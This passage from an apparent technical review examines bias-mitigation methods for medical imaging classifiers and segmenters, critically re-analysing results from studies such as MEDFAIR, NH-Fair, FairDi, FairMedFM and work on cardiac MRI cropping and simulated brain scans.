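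The largest AUC gaps were between four age bands (0.150) and between six assessment centres (0.104), which the paper calls a to f. The gap between centres was surprising because they all used the same type of scanner and followed the same protocol. Performance was worst at centre f. Age, sex and image quality did not explain this. Prevalence did not explain it either, since 76% of centre f's images came from people with hypertension, within the 69–80% range of the other centres. The centres were also about equally represented. The network's internal features for centre f's images differed from those for the other centres, but the researchers could not explain why.

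They then tested eight bias mitigation methods for age, centre and sex, and checked whether overall performance fell, which would suggest levelling down. For age, only SWAD, the weight-averaging method, kept overall AUC at the ERM level.

However, overall AUC is an imperfect check, because a model can raise it by ranking older people above younger ones, who have hypertension less often. ERM's overall AUC was slightly higher than its AUC in any single age band. A method that hides age could therefore lower overall AUC without ranking people of the same age any less accurately. As with MEDFAIR, the lowest and highest group AUCs are a more direct check.

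| Method | Age: lowest / highest AUC | Age gap | Centre: lowest / highest AUC | Centre gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.550 / 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.642 / 0.746 | 0.104 |
| DomainInd | 0.602 / 0.703 | 0.101 | 0.646 / 0.752 | 0.106 |
| SWAD | 0.571 / 0.701 | 0.130 | 0.650 / 0.745 | 0.095 |
| LNL | 0.521 / 0.628 | 0.107 | 0.584 / 0.673 | 0.089 |
| ODR | 0.507 / 0.681 | 0.174 | 0.626 / 0.723 | 0.097 |
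| Resampling | 0.497 / 0.682 | 0.185 | 0.645 / 0.743 | 0.098 |
| Resampling with SWAD | 0.496 / 0.687 | 0.191 | 0.641 / 0.738 | 0.097 |
| GroupDRO | 0.472 / 0.619 | 0.147 | 0.637 / 0.742 | 0.105 |

The eighth method sets a separate threshold for each group, which leaves these AUCs unchanged.

For age, five methods lowered both the lowest and the highest AUC. LNL narrowed the gap between them by 0.043, while GroupDRO lowered both by about 0.08 and barely changed the gap. Under both methods, the highest AUC for any age band was below 0.63. The three younger bands had probably all started above that, so both methods seem to have lowered AUC for every group. For centres, LNL and ODR again narrowed the gap while lowering both the lowest and the highest AUC.

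Alloula and colleagues conclude that no method achieved its intended effect, with DomainInd as a partial exception for age. DomainInd raised the lowest AUC by 0.052 and the lowest true positive rate from 64% to 74%, although overall performance fell slightly and the lowest precision (the share of positive results that are correct) fell from 72% to 70%. But the oldest age band supplies only 2.5% of the images, or about 200 in the test set, and the reported error rates imply that only about 30 of those show people without hypertension. An AUC based on so few people without the condition has a standard error of more than 0.05, so the gain could be chance.

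Separate thresholds also helped with age but not with centres. They raised the lowest true positive rate among the age bands from 64% to 77%, but lowered the lowest rate among the centres from 78% to 76% and almost doubled the accuracy gap between centres.

The age gap may partly reflect the gap between centres. In the appendix, centre f is the only centre with results for people over 70, and its AUC for them, 0.550, is the same as the AUC for the whole age band. Everyone over 70, the worst-served age band, therefore apparently came from centre f, which was also the worst-served centre. Centre f had the lowest AUC, or tied for it, in each of the younger bands too. A method that balances age bands would treat the low AUC in the over-70 band as a problem with age.

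Zietlow and colleagues' explanation for such failures, a near-perfect fit to the training images, does not apply here. The network's AUC was only 0.03 higher on training images than on test images, and a centre gap of about 0.07 already existed during training. No method raised the lowest centre AUC by more than 0.008. The researchers suggest that the network may already be doing as well as centre f's images allow, in which case no change to training would help.

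### Bias planted in simulated brain scans

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of unknown causes by making their own data. They deformed a template of an average brain to create 2,002 three-dimensional scans of imaginary people. A change in one small region, the left insular cortex, represented disease. A change in a second region marked membership of the "bias group", and it appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones.

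They made three versions of every brain: one with the second change next to the disease region, one with it in the opposite hemisphere, and one without it. Everything else stayed the same, including the network's starting weights, so any extra gap between the groups had to come from the planted change. These are the results, in percent, with the change next to the disease region and the bias group first in each pair.

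| Training | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.2 / 87.2 | 93.9 / 73.5 | 26.8 / 7.8 |
| Reweighing | 84.7 / 84.0 | 84.3 / 84.7 | 14.4 / 16.3 |
| Unlearning | 87.3 / 86.0 | 92.7 / 81.5 | 26.8 / 12.4 |
| Separate model for each group | 88.1 / 87.4 | 92.7 / 72.1 | 24.1 / 6.9 |
| ERM on scans without the planted change | 85.2 / 84.4 | 85.4 / 86.5 | 15.3 / 16.4 |

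ERM used the planted change as a shortcut. It found more of the disease in the bias group but also raised far more false alarms there.

Reweighing makes some training images count more than others. In its standard form, diseased brains with the planted change and healthy brains without it would get a weight of about 0.71, and the two rarer combinations would get about 1.67. Each of the four combinations then carries a quarter of the total weight, so the change no longer predicts disease. Reweighing reduced the part of the gap in true positive rate that came from the planted change from 22.1 percentage points to 0.4.

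Accuracy also fell in both groups, by about three and a half points in one and three in the other. The drop isn't a failure of the method, because the test scans contained the same link as the training scans, as in any random split of biased data, and accuracy returned to roughly the level seen with scans that lacked the planted change. With the same design, Stanley and colleagues could also have tested the reweighted model on brains without the link, where it should beat ERM, but they do not report doing so.

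Unlearning, a form of fair representation learning, removed less. The part of the gap in true positive rate due to the planted change fell to 12.2 points when the change was next to the disease region, and from 17.4 to 4.6 when it was in the other hemisphere. The researchers report that a classifier trained to detect the bias group from the network's features fell to chance level, but the features must still have contained information about the group. When the change was next to the disease region, the corrected network still diagnosed disease in roughly three quarters of the bias group and a third of the other group, so guessing the group from the diagnosis would be right about 70% of the time.

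Unlearning also lowered overall accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3% on the scans without the planted change, where there was nothing to remove. The false positive rate became erratic too, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across five training runs. A developer who suspects the wrong attribute could therefore make a model worse by using unlearning.

Separate models also appear to remove the disparity, but only because the paper's baseline for them, separate models trained on unbiased scans, already had a gap of 22.9 points. One model was trained mostly on diseased brains and the other mostly on healthy ones, so each learned to favour the more common answer.

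Simulation can show whether a method removes a particular known bias and what the method does when that bias is absent. Real scans don't allow this comparison, because nobody has scans of the same patients without the bias. Simulation cannot show how often real bias resembles the simulated kind. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, points out that real images contain many interacting biases, while this tool's biases are local deformations or simple changes in brightness. Reweighing also had perfect information about which brains carried the change. Stanley and colleagues tested only one network and say that their results probably do not carry over directly to models for real patients.

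### Grouping patients by the cause or by the visible gap

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods fail because developers give them the wrong groups. Its design was based on a real case in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex and resampling by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model was using these objects to predict disease. When they balanced the test images for the objects, the performance gap between the sexes disappeared.

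To reproduce this, the team selected CheXpert images so that a pacemaker usually went together with fluid around the lungs. The two were both present or both absent in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. They were not linked in the test images. The team built similar versions of three non-medical datasets and trained 306 models with four of the MEDFAIR methods and ERM, changing only the groups given to the methods. The table shows results for GroupDRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets, and uses the X-ray names for the groups.

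| Groups given to the method | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Pacemaker | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Pacemaker, disease and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |

The best way to help the worse-served sex was to give more weight to the rare images that showed a pacemaker without the disease or the disease without a pacemaker. Resampling by sex did not change the link between pacemaker and disease, because men and women were already equally common in the training images. Grouping by pacemaker alone also failed, because half the images already showed one.

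Across all four methods and datasets, grouping by the visible disparity lowered overall AUC in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that when the cause is unknown, it may be better not to use a mitigation method. They think this could partly explain the disappointing results of MEDFAIR and similar studies. That is plausible, since the overlap between age and centre in the retinal data could have this effect. But the experiment covers only one type of bias, and the researchers knew exactly what bias they had introduced. Mitigation did not require perfect knowledge, though, as GroupDRO and resampling still beat ERM when a large minority of the pacemaker-and-disease group labels were wrong.

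### Heart scans and the area outside the heart

Networks that outline the heart on MRI scans do worse for Black people when the training data contain few of them. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, investigated why, using UK Biobank scans of 218 Black and 218 white people matched by age and sex. They trained a second network to predict race. Its accuracy was 96% from the scans but only 74% from outlines drawn by experts, so most of the difference between the groups was in the images rather than the outlines. Its accuracy from the scans was still 91% when the heart was blurred out, but fell to 55%, close to chance, when everything except the heart was cropped away.

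Body fat under the skin and image artefacts were likely causes of the bias. Lee and colleagues also found that scan year predicted how well the segmentation network performed for Black people. They ruled out scan year as the cause after matching the groups by year, repeating the experiment and finding the same bias. Training the network on cropped scans reduced the gap between the groups but did not close it.

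*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* used this finding to choose a remedy. The training set had 4,221 white people and only 15 Black people, an imbalance that the researchers chose so that the bias would be large. They measured performance with the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted outline P and the expert's outline E:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|P \cap E|}{|P| + |E|}$$

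A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Since a clinic has no expert outline to crop by, the researchers also tested a two-stage version, in which one network finds the heart and a second network outlines it on the cropped scan. These are the median Dice scores for white and Black people:

| Scans | Training | UK Biobank (white / Black) | Second hospital (white / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
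| Full | ERM | 0.896 / 0.846 | 0.886 / 0.879 |
| Full | Oversampling | 0.894 / 0.891 | 0.885 / 0.872 |
| Full | GroupDRO | 0.893 / 0.865 | – |
| Full | Reweighing | 0.891 / 0.831 | – |
| Cropped by expert outline | ERM | 0.917 / 0.888 | 0.931 / 0.916 |
| Cropped by expert outline | Oversampling | 0.906 / 0.914 | 0.918 / 0.906 |
| Cropped in two stages | ERM | 0.959 / 0.937 | 0.917 / 0.903 |
| Cropped in two stages | Oversampling | 0.958 / 0.941 | 0.928 / 0.920 |

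Cropping improved performance for both groups, in UK Biobank and at the second hospital, so this was not levelling down. Reweighing had worked very well on the simulated brains, but on the full scans it reduced performance for both groups. It gave each Black person about 280 times the weight of each white person, so most training steps probably changed the network very little and a few changed it a lot.

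The result is good news for patients, but it does not show that researchers must know the cause of a bias to fix it. Oversampling, a standard method, cut the gap in UK Biobank from 0.050 to 0.003 with almost no loss for white people, while cropping alone left a larger gap. Oversampling also addressed a known cause, since the researchers had created the shortage of Black people themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing the source of bias. Scores for White people, who had not been at a disadvantage, rose as well, by 0.063 with two-stage cropping. Cropping makes the task easier for everyone, and a developer who had never looked at race might have tried it. The two-stage scores in UK Biobank are also oddly high. They were higher than the scores from cropping with expert outlines, which the researchers had expected to be the upper limit. At the second hospital, the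 order was reversed for ERM. The paper suggests that the first network's slightly larger crops left in useful context, but that would not explain the reversal.

Cropping reduced the Dice gap from 0.050 to about 0.02, but the gap in Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two outlines are at their worst point, stayed at nearly 3 mm. That distance fell from 6.7 to 3.8 mm for white people and from 9.4 to 6.6 mm for Black people. Adding oversampling reduced the gap to 1.2 mm. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) notes that a network can also find the right area but give it the wrong name, an error that is easy to miss in an average overlap score such as Dice.

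The combination of two-stage cropping and oversampling, which worked best for Black people, also failed in a test with Asian people. Cropping alone raised Asian people's median score from 0.851 to 0.936, but adding oversampling lowered it to 0.895. White people's median score stayed at 0.958.

### Correcting the image before the diagnosis

Some scanners use a neural network to turn the noisy result of a low-dose or fast scan into a clean image, a step called reconstruction. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether this step adds bias, using chest X-rays and brain tumour scans. They ran the same diagnostic networks on original and reconstructed images, so they could attribute any new bias to reconstruction.

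Reconstruction increased the median sex bias by 24.1%. Adding a fairness penalty when training the reconstruction network reduced that increase to 7.6%, and the paper reports the difference as a 16.5% median improvement. The penalty therefore removed most of the bias that reconstruction had added, but it did not make the diagnosis fairer than it was on the original images. These changes are small, because the classifiers' error rates for men and women differed by about five percentage points on average, and 16.5% of that is less than one point.

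Diagnostic performance fell negligibly on chest X-rays and by about 3% on the brain scans. Wohlrapp and colleagues advise developers to correct the diagnostic network first, since most of the bias comes from it.

### Whether finding the cause first improves the result

Only the pacemaker experiment compares the same methods with and without knowledge of the cause, and that knowledge made a large difference. The retinal, brain and heart studies can't be compared with one another this way because they differ in organ, task, measure and size of bias. None of these studies ran a direct test on real data. Such a test would give two teams the same biased model. One team would apply standard methods immediately, the other would investigate the bias first, and both would test their results at another hospital.

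The search for a cause can also fail, as it did for centre f. Successful searches are probably easier to publish, so the literature may make investigation look more reliable than it is. When a search succeeds, the remedy can be simple. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views rather than for different races.

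Automated searches may help when nobody knows which patients are affected. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested algorithms that look for groups of images on which a model does badly and then describe those groups using the patients' records. The algorithms found performance gaps in synthetic and real data. Their descriptions can suggest a cause, but someone still has to check it, as Lee and colleagues did with the year of the scan.

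## Later benchmarks: newer methods and pretrained models

A developer who can't find the cause of a gap has to choose a mitigation method by its past results. MEDFAIR helps little with that choice, since none of its methods significantly beat ERM and it tried only 20 settings per method on one small network. Later benchmarks cover newer methods, more tuning and much larger pretrained models. They again found that most methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ERM, although one form of data augmentation did fairly well. They also show that a small change to the baseline can determine how many methods appear to work.

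### Thirteen methods with more tuning

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduced NH-Fair, a benchmark that compares ERM with thirteen methods on seven image datasets, two of them medical.

| Dataset | Images | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion | Age (under or over 60) |
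| Fitzpatrick17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition | Lighter or darker skin |
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Sex |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Sex | White or non-white |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Race (seven categories) | Sex |
| Facet | 30,000 | Whether a face is visible | Sex |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Land bird or waterbird | Land or water background |

The methods include resampling, GroupDRO, LAFTR, separate final layers and OxonFair, the threshold method of Delaney and colleagues. Among the newer methods, GapReg and MCDP add fairness penalties to the loss. FSCL trains the network to produce similar features for images with the same label, regardless of group. DFR retrains only the final layer, using a dataset with equal numbers of images from each group. Bias mimicking resamples the images so that group and label are no longer linked.

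Every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-18. Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 settings for each method on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. They measured AUC on the skin datasets and accuracy on the others. They generally split the images at random in every dataset except Waterbirds, so those tests are in-distribution.

They chose the ERM model by distance to optimal, one of MEDFAIR's three selection rules, then compared every candidate from the other methods with it on the validation images. If any candidates did better than ERM for both groups, they kept the one with the smallest gap. Otherwise, they kept the candidate with the smallest gap among those that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense. If there were none, they took the candidate closest to ERM among those that did worse for both groups.

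### Counting gains and losses

These are the results on the test images, as the number of datasets in each category. OxonFair has results for only six datasets because it can't handle FairFace's seven categories.

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served gains | Only the better-served gains | Both groups lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
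| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bias mimicking | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate final layers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| OxonFair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Influential sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

Both groups lost in 39 of the 90 results and gained in 29, which is weak evidence that the methods do more harm than good. A method with no real effect would also land in one of the four columns every time, and both groups would often move together because they share a network. Of the 68 results in which both groups moved the same way, 39 were losses, and a fair coin would give 39 or more heads in 68 throws about 14% of the time. The results also aren't independent, because all the methods on a dataset share one ERM baseline.

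The counts for single methods are sometimes more informative. If a useless method had a one in three chance of landing in the first column on each dataset, it would do so on all seven about once in 2,200 attempts. RandAugment's record is therefore unlikely to be luck, even as the best of thirteen. Influential sampling may have done badly because it trains on fewer images than ERM. It starts with only part of the training set and adds images that seem likely to improve fairness or accuracy.

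NH-Fair also includes the rank tests that MEDFAIR used, but seven datasets are too few for them. With ERM and twelve methods (excluding OxonFair), two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 for the difference to be significant. ERM's average rank on worst-group performance is about 6.1, so even a method that ranked first on every dataset could not have been significantly better.

### Selection and luck

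Only 49 of the 90 results fell in the same category on the test images as on the validation images. The most extreme case was DFR, which improved both groups on all seven datasets on validation images but on only two on test images. With 100 or more candidates, some will beat ERM for both groups on the validation images by chance, and the selection rule selects for those candidates.

The rule can also make a method look worse than it is. On HAM10000, the GroupDRO model selected under the rule had an overall AUC of 87.66 and a worst-group AUC of 83.98, both below ERM's 88.35 and 84.67. Selecting the GroupDRO model by best overall AUC instead gave 88.96 and 85.23, both above ERM. The validation set has about 1,000 images, and only about 140 show malignant lesions, so a small gap between age groups there is partly luck, and choosing the model with the smallest gap can mean rejecting a better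 one.

Tan and colleagues ran everything five times, and much of the variation came from which images were in the test set. CLIP, a pretrained model that they tested without further training, should score a given image the same way every time. Its worst-group AUC on HAM10000 nevertheless had a standard deviation of four points between runs. (CLIP did little better than chance there, and an AUC near 50 varies more than one near 90.)

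One of LAFTR's three successes may come from a single run. On Facet, its accuracy averaged 70.74%, compared with 67.55% for ERM, but its standard deviation was 7.49 points, while no other method's exceeded 1.2. One run near 84% and four near 67% would produce that average and standard deviation, in which case LAFTR would usually have done no better than ERM.

### A different optimiser changes the verdict

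An optimiser is the rule that turns errors on a batch of images into changes to the network's weights. Researchers often use the same optimiser for every method and dataset. Tan and colleagues found that, in most of their comparisons, the choice of optimiser affected both performance and fairness more than batch size or network depth did.

On HAM10000, ERM had a worst-group AUC of 84.68 when trained with the SGD optimiser and 81.74 with Adam. Three of the thirteen methods beat the SGD result, and eleven beat the Adam result. A researcher who had trained ERM only with Adam could have reported that nearly every method helps the worst-served group.

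The ERM baseline on Fitzpatrick17k could have been stronger. Nine methods beat it on both overall and worst-group AUC, but the main search covered only SGD and Adam. In a separate experiment, switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, raised ERM's overall AUC from 89.74 to 91.37 and its worst-group AUC from 88.39 to 90.45. Only MCDP beat both of these higher figures, the second by just 0.04. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the nine methods, since AdamW might have improved them too and the optimiser was chosen by its test results. Still, even after well over 100 tries, a baseline can be improved by a change unrelated to fairness.

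Nine methods also beat ERM on both measures on Waterbirds. Two of them, DFR and OxonFair, stay at least two points ahead even when ERM uses its best optimiser. Waterbirds is the only dataset whose test images deliberately differ from the training images. Its test images have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so methods that stop a network from relying on the background should help. Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may make fairness methods look more effective than they are at reducing differences between groups of people.

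### Better equalised odds, worse diagnosis

The HAM10000 results show how little the equalised odds score, which has a maximum of 100, reveals about a diagnostic model.

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 86.79 |
| Bias mimicking | 89.54 | 86.49 | 3.04 | 85.65 |
| FSCL | 89.40 | 85.89 | 3.71 | 84.57 |
| GapReg | 84.97 | 82.57 | 3.07 | 98.15 |
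| MCDP | 82.96 | 80.29 | 3.10 | 99.52 |
| OxonFair | 88.46 | 83.83 | 5.46 | 99.27 |

MCDP has the highest equalised odds score and the lowest AUC. Its worst-group AUC is 4.4 points below ERM's, and adding the gap to the worst-group figure shows that the better-served group lost about 5.4. These losses are several times what variation between runs would explain. The AUC gap shrank by one point, so by that measure too MCDP would pass for a fairness improvement. (An appendix gives ERM's equalised odds score as 88.17, which makes no difference here.)

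MCDP's decisions were probably even less useful than its AUC suggests. The shares of positive results in the two age groups differed by only 0.42 percentage points. If malignancy were 15 points more common in the older group, a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would produce a difference of nine points. A difference near zero, together with nearly equal error rates, suggests that the decisions hardly depended on the lesion. A classifier that called every lesion benign would satisfy equalised odds perfectly and be right 86% of the time.

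OxonFair has almost the same equalised odds score as MCDP, but its overall AUC is level with ERM's and its worst-group AUC is less than a point lower. A network can therefore get a near-perfect score without ranking patients badly. OxonFair's shares of positive results were also nearly equal, so a clinic using its thresholds might miss just as many cancers. But the clinic could choose better thresholds without retraining, because the ranking is intact.

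### LAFTR's gain on skin photographs

On Fitzpatrick17k, LAFTR had a higher overall AUC than ERM (90.95 vs. 89.74) and a higher worst-group AUC (89.67 vs. 88.39). This looks like a counterexample to the impossibility proof of Jones and colleagues, since LAFTR is an adversarial method and the images were split at random.

Chance is one explanation for these differences. Judging by the variation between the five runs, the overall difference is about 2.4 standard errors and the worst-group difference about 1.9. Those would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but NH-Fair has 90 results. On HAM10000, LAFTR's worst-group AUC was three points below ERM's.

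Limited data could also produce a real gain. The proof assumes unlimited data, but Fitzpatrick17k has only about 1,800 malignant training images, so ERM may have learned accidental links between skin type and diagnosis that LAFTR avoided. LAFTR's adversary might also reduce overfitting for reasons largely unrelated to skin type. ERM clearly had room to improve, because using AdamW with it produced a larger gain than LAFTR did.

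It's also doubtful that LAFTR removed much group information. Its equalised odds score was 93.68, slightly below ERM's 94.92, and the difference between the groups' shares of positive results was the same as under ERM. The selection rule favours candidates that beat ERM for both groups, so the chosen model probably had a weak adversary. The proof does not apply to a method that leaves the group information in place. Tan and colleagues did not try to predict skin type from the features of both models, which would have been a better test.

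### Data augmentation

RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotations and shifts, to each training image. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes because they could hide differences in skin type. RandAugment needs no group labels and added about 2% to the average running time, compared with nearly 50% for LAFTR.

Tan and colleagues conclude that RandAugment consistently narrows differences between groups without a loss of performance. In their results, however, the gap widened on five of the seven datasets, although by only 0.04 points on CelebA. RandAugment more reliably raised performance for both groups, which makes it a good choice for max-min fairness but not a reliable way to equalize performance. Worst-group AUC on Fitzpatrick17k rose by 1.8 points. On HAM10000, it stayed at 84.67 while the better-served group gained about 0.9, so the gap grew without harming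 either group.

Not every form of augmentation has this advantage. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered performance for both groups on three datasets. RandAugment also had mixed results when added to weaker methods on HAM10000. It raised MCDP's worst-group AUC from 80.29 to 84.35, still slightly below plain ERM, and lowered GapReg's by a point.

RandAugment ignores group membership, so one could fairly call it a better-tuned form of ERM. Any new method that uses augmentation should therefore be compared with a baseline that also uses augmentation.

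### A method that reports gains for every group

In *Fair Distillation*, Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) designed FairDi to avoid choosing between groups during training. They first train a network on all patients with identity scaling, a loss that gives more weight to difficult images and badly served groups. They then freeze the network and train a new final layer, called a teacher, for each group, using only that group's images. Last, they train a single final layer, the student, mostly to reproduce the prediction of the teacher for each patient's group.

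FairDi had an average worst-group AUC of 90.5 across eleven dataset-attribute pairs from five of MEDFAIR's datasets, compared with 80.8 for ERM and 83.5 for SWAD. Its average gap between groups was 1.7 points, down from 5.9 under ERM. These gains are far larger than any in MEDFAIR or NH-Fair.

The paper's average ranks for worst-group AUC show FairDi significantly better than ERM and GroupDRO, but not SWAD or identity scaling alone, although the paper claims a significant improvement over all four. With five methods and eleven pairs, two average ranks must differ by about 1.84 for the difference to be significant. FairDi's average rank was 1.36, compared with 2.64 for SWAD and 2.73 for identity scaling alone.

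The baseline was not tuned as well as FairDi in at least one respect: Masroor and colleagues trained FairDi with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, but trained the plain ERM baseline without it. Their step-by-step comparison shows how much CutMix matters. The figures are AUCs for women and men.

| Training | HAM10000 (women / men) | PAPILA (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
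| ERM | 88.3 / 89.6 | 84.5 / 82.7 |
| ERM with CutMix | 87.9 / 91.6 | 97.1 / 82.1 |
| Identity scaling | 91.5 / 92.2 | 89.1 / 92.4 |
| Identity scaling with CutMix | 92.8 / 92.9 | 94.7 / 91.9 |
| FairDi | 95.5 / 95.5 | 95.1 / 98.6 |

On PAPILA, CutMix alone raised ERM's overall AUC from 84.3 to 91.4, which is more than 60% of FairDi's total gain. But all of that benefit went to women, and the gap between the sexes grew from 2 to 15 points. On HAM10000, CutMix accounted for less than a tenth of the overall gain. The missing augmentation therefore can't explain FairDi's advantage for the worse-served sex. Identity scaling with CutMix can explain much of it, since that combination already achieved about 60% of the worst-group gain on HAM10000 and 75% on PAPILA.

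The rest of the gain is harder to explain. The teachers and the student use the same frozen features as the network from the first step, and each adds only about 500 new weights. On HAM10000, refitting that one layer raised overall AUC by 2.6 points. Perhaps the original final layer was a poor fit. A useful control would refit ERM's final layer in the same way, without teachers. PAPILA is so small that its figures would be uncertain even with an ideal baseline.

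Mottez and colleagues report that their boosted decision trees reduced bias about as well as adversarial training, reweighting and augmentation, or better, with a fraction of the computation. Boosted trees are a more flexible classifier than the ordinary final layer they replaced, so some of the improvement may come from that flexibility rather than from anything specific to fairness.

Claims of smaller gaps between groups deserve more suspicion than claims of better performance, because differences in gaps are harder to establish. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* compared six strategies over 15 X-ray findings. The strategies differed very clearly in worst-group AUC but not significantly in the spread of AUC across groups.

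### Foundation models for medical images

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early large comparison of such models in medical imaging, tested 20 models on 17 datasets, nine for classification and eight for segmentation (outlining organs or lesions). The AUC gap between groups averaged more than five points.

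The direction of the gap often depended on the dataset. Most models did better for women on MIMIC-CXR and better for men on FairVLMed10k, an eye dataset. This suggests that switching pretrained models will not reliably remove a gap, because something in the images or labels favours one group.

The mitigation tests were much smaller than the rest of the benchmark. Jin and colleagues tried three methods for classification and averaged the results over MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and FairVLMed10k. They adapted the models either by training only a new final layer or by using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside an otherwise frozen network.

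| Adaptation | Method | AUC, women | AUC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| | GroupDRO | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| | LAFTR | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |
| | Resampling | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
| Final layer only | None | 75.51 | 76.04 | 0.53 |
| | GroupDRO | 75.15 | 75.68 | 0.54 |
| | LAFTR | 76.15 | 75.69 | 0.46 |
| | Resampling | 76.01 | 75.45 | 0.56 |

GroupDRO and LAFTR, when used with LoRA, narrowed the AUC gap between women and men but lowered AUC for both. Resampling with LoRA raised both AUCs by about a point and hardly changed the gap. When only a new final layer was trained, the changes were under 0.7 points. LoRA without any mitigation gave both sexes much higher AUCs than any of the three methods did with only a new final layer, so a developer would gain more from using LoRA than from any of these methods.

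The gaps in this table are differences between averages across datasets, so opposite gaps can cancel out. If models perform better for women on one dataset and for men on another, a method could double both gaps without changing the gap in the table.

Segmentation results on HAM10000 were also mixed. Before mitigation, the adapted model's Dice score was about 91 for both sexes. Resampling and a method that gives more weight to badly served groups each raised the score by more than half a point for both sexes. A third method, InD, lowered it by 1.4 points for women and 2.7 for men, and widened the gap between the sexes.

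Newer work has looked more at how developers adapt pretrained models than at standard mitigation methods. One exception is the experiment in which Askari and Golnari erased demographic information from two pretrained networks. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze RAD-DINO, one of those two networks, and compared three ways of using its features to predict eight labels in MIMIC-CXR.

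The most elaborate version, attention pooling, combines features from four layers of the network and has 37.8 million trainable weights. It had the highest AUC for all eight labels. Using it instead of a simple linear classifier raised AUC from 0.79 to 0.86 for pneumonia and from 0.81 to 0.84 for "no finding". The differences between groups shrank for some labels and grew for others. Even where they grew, most groups probably gained, because overall AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.07.

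Gupta and colleagues also found that models encoding race more strongly did not have larger performance gaps between groups. When they pooled only early layers, a classifier could predict race with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.95 for late layers, yet the early layers produced some of the largest gaps. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found larger gaps in models that encoded more demographic information. However, Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold across many trained models, while Gupta and colleagues compared AUCs across a few versions of one model. AUC differs little between racial groups in chest X-rays, so their experiment had smaller differences to detect. Their result still suggests that developers should measure each group's performance directly rather than infer it from how well the features predict race.

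### Larger vision-language models

NH-Fair also covers vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Tan and colleagues tested twelve of them, from four families, without further training. The table compares the results of the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the five non-medical datasets.

| Family | Size (billions of weights) | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
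|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 68.2 → 70.8 | 66.1 → 66.9 | 3.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 77.4 → 78.4 | 75.7 → 76.3 | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 67.3 → 75.8 | 61.6 → 74.4 | 10.5 → 3.2 |
| Llama | 11 → 109 | 74.5 → 78.7 | 69.3 → 76.1 | 10.1 → 5.1 |

The performance gap between groups grew with model size in two families and shrank in the other two, so larger models do not reliably narrow it. Worst-group accuracy was higher for the largest model in every family, though by less than a point in two of them. Size therefore had a modest benefit by the standard of max-min fairness.

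The averages depend heavily on single datasets. The middle-sized Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, had an average gap of 7.7 points, larger than that of either other Qwen model. Most of that gap came from CelebA, where it correctly judged whether hair was wavy only 43% of the time. Rewording the question lowered its accuracy there further. The largest Llama model is from a newer generation than the smallest, so its improvement may not come from size. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

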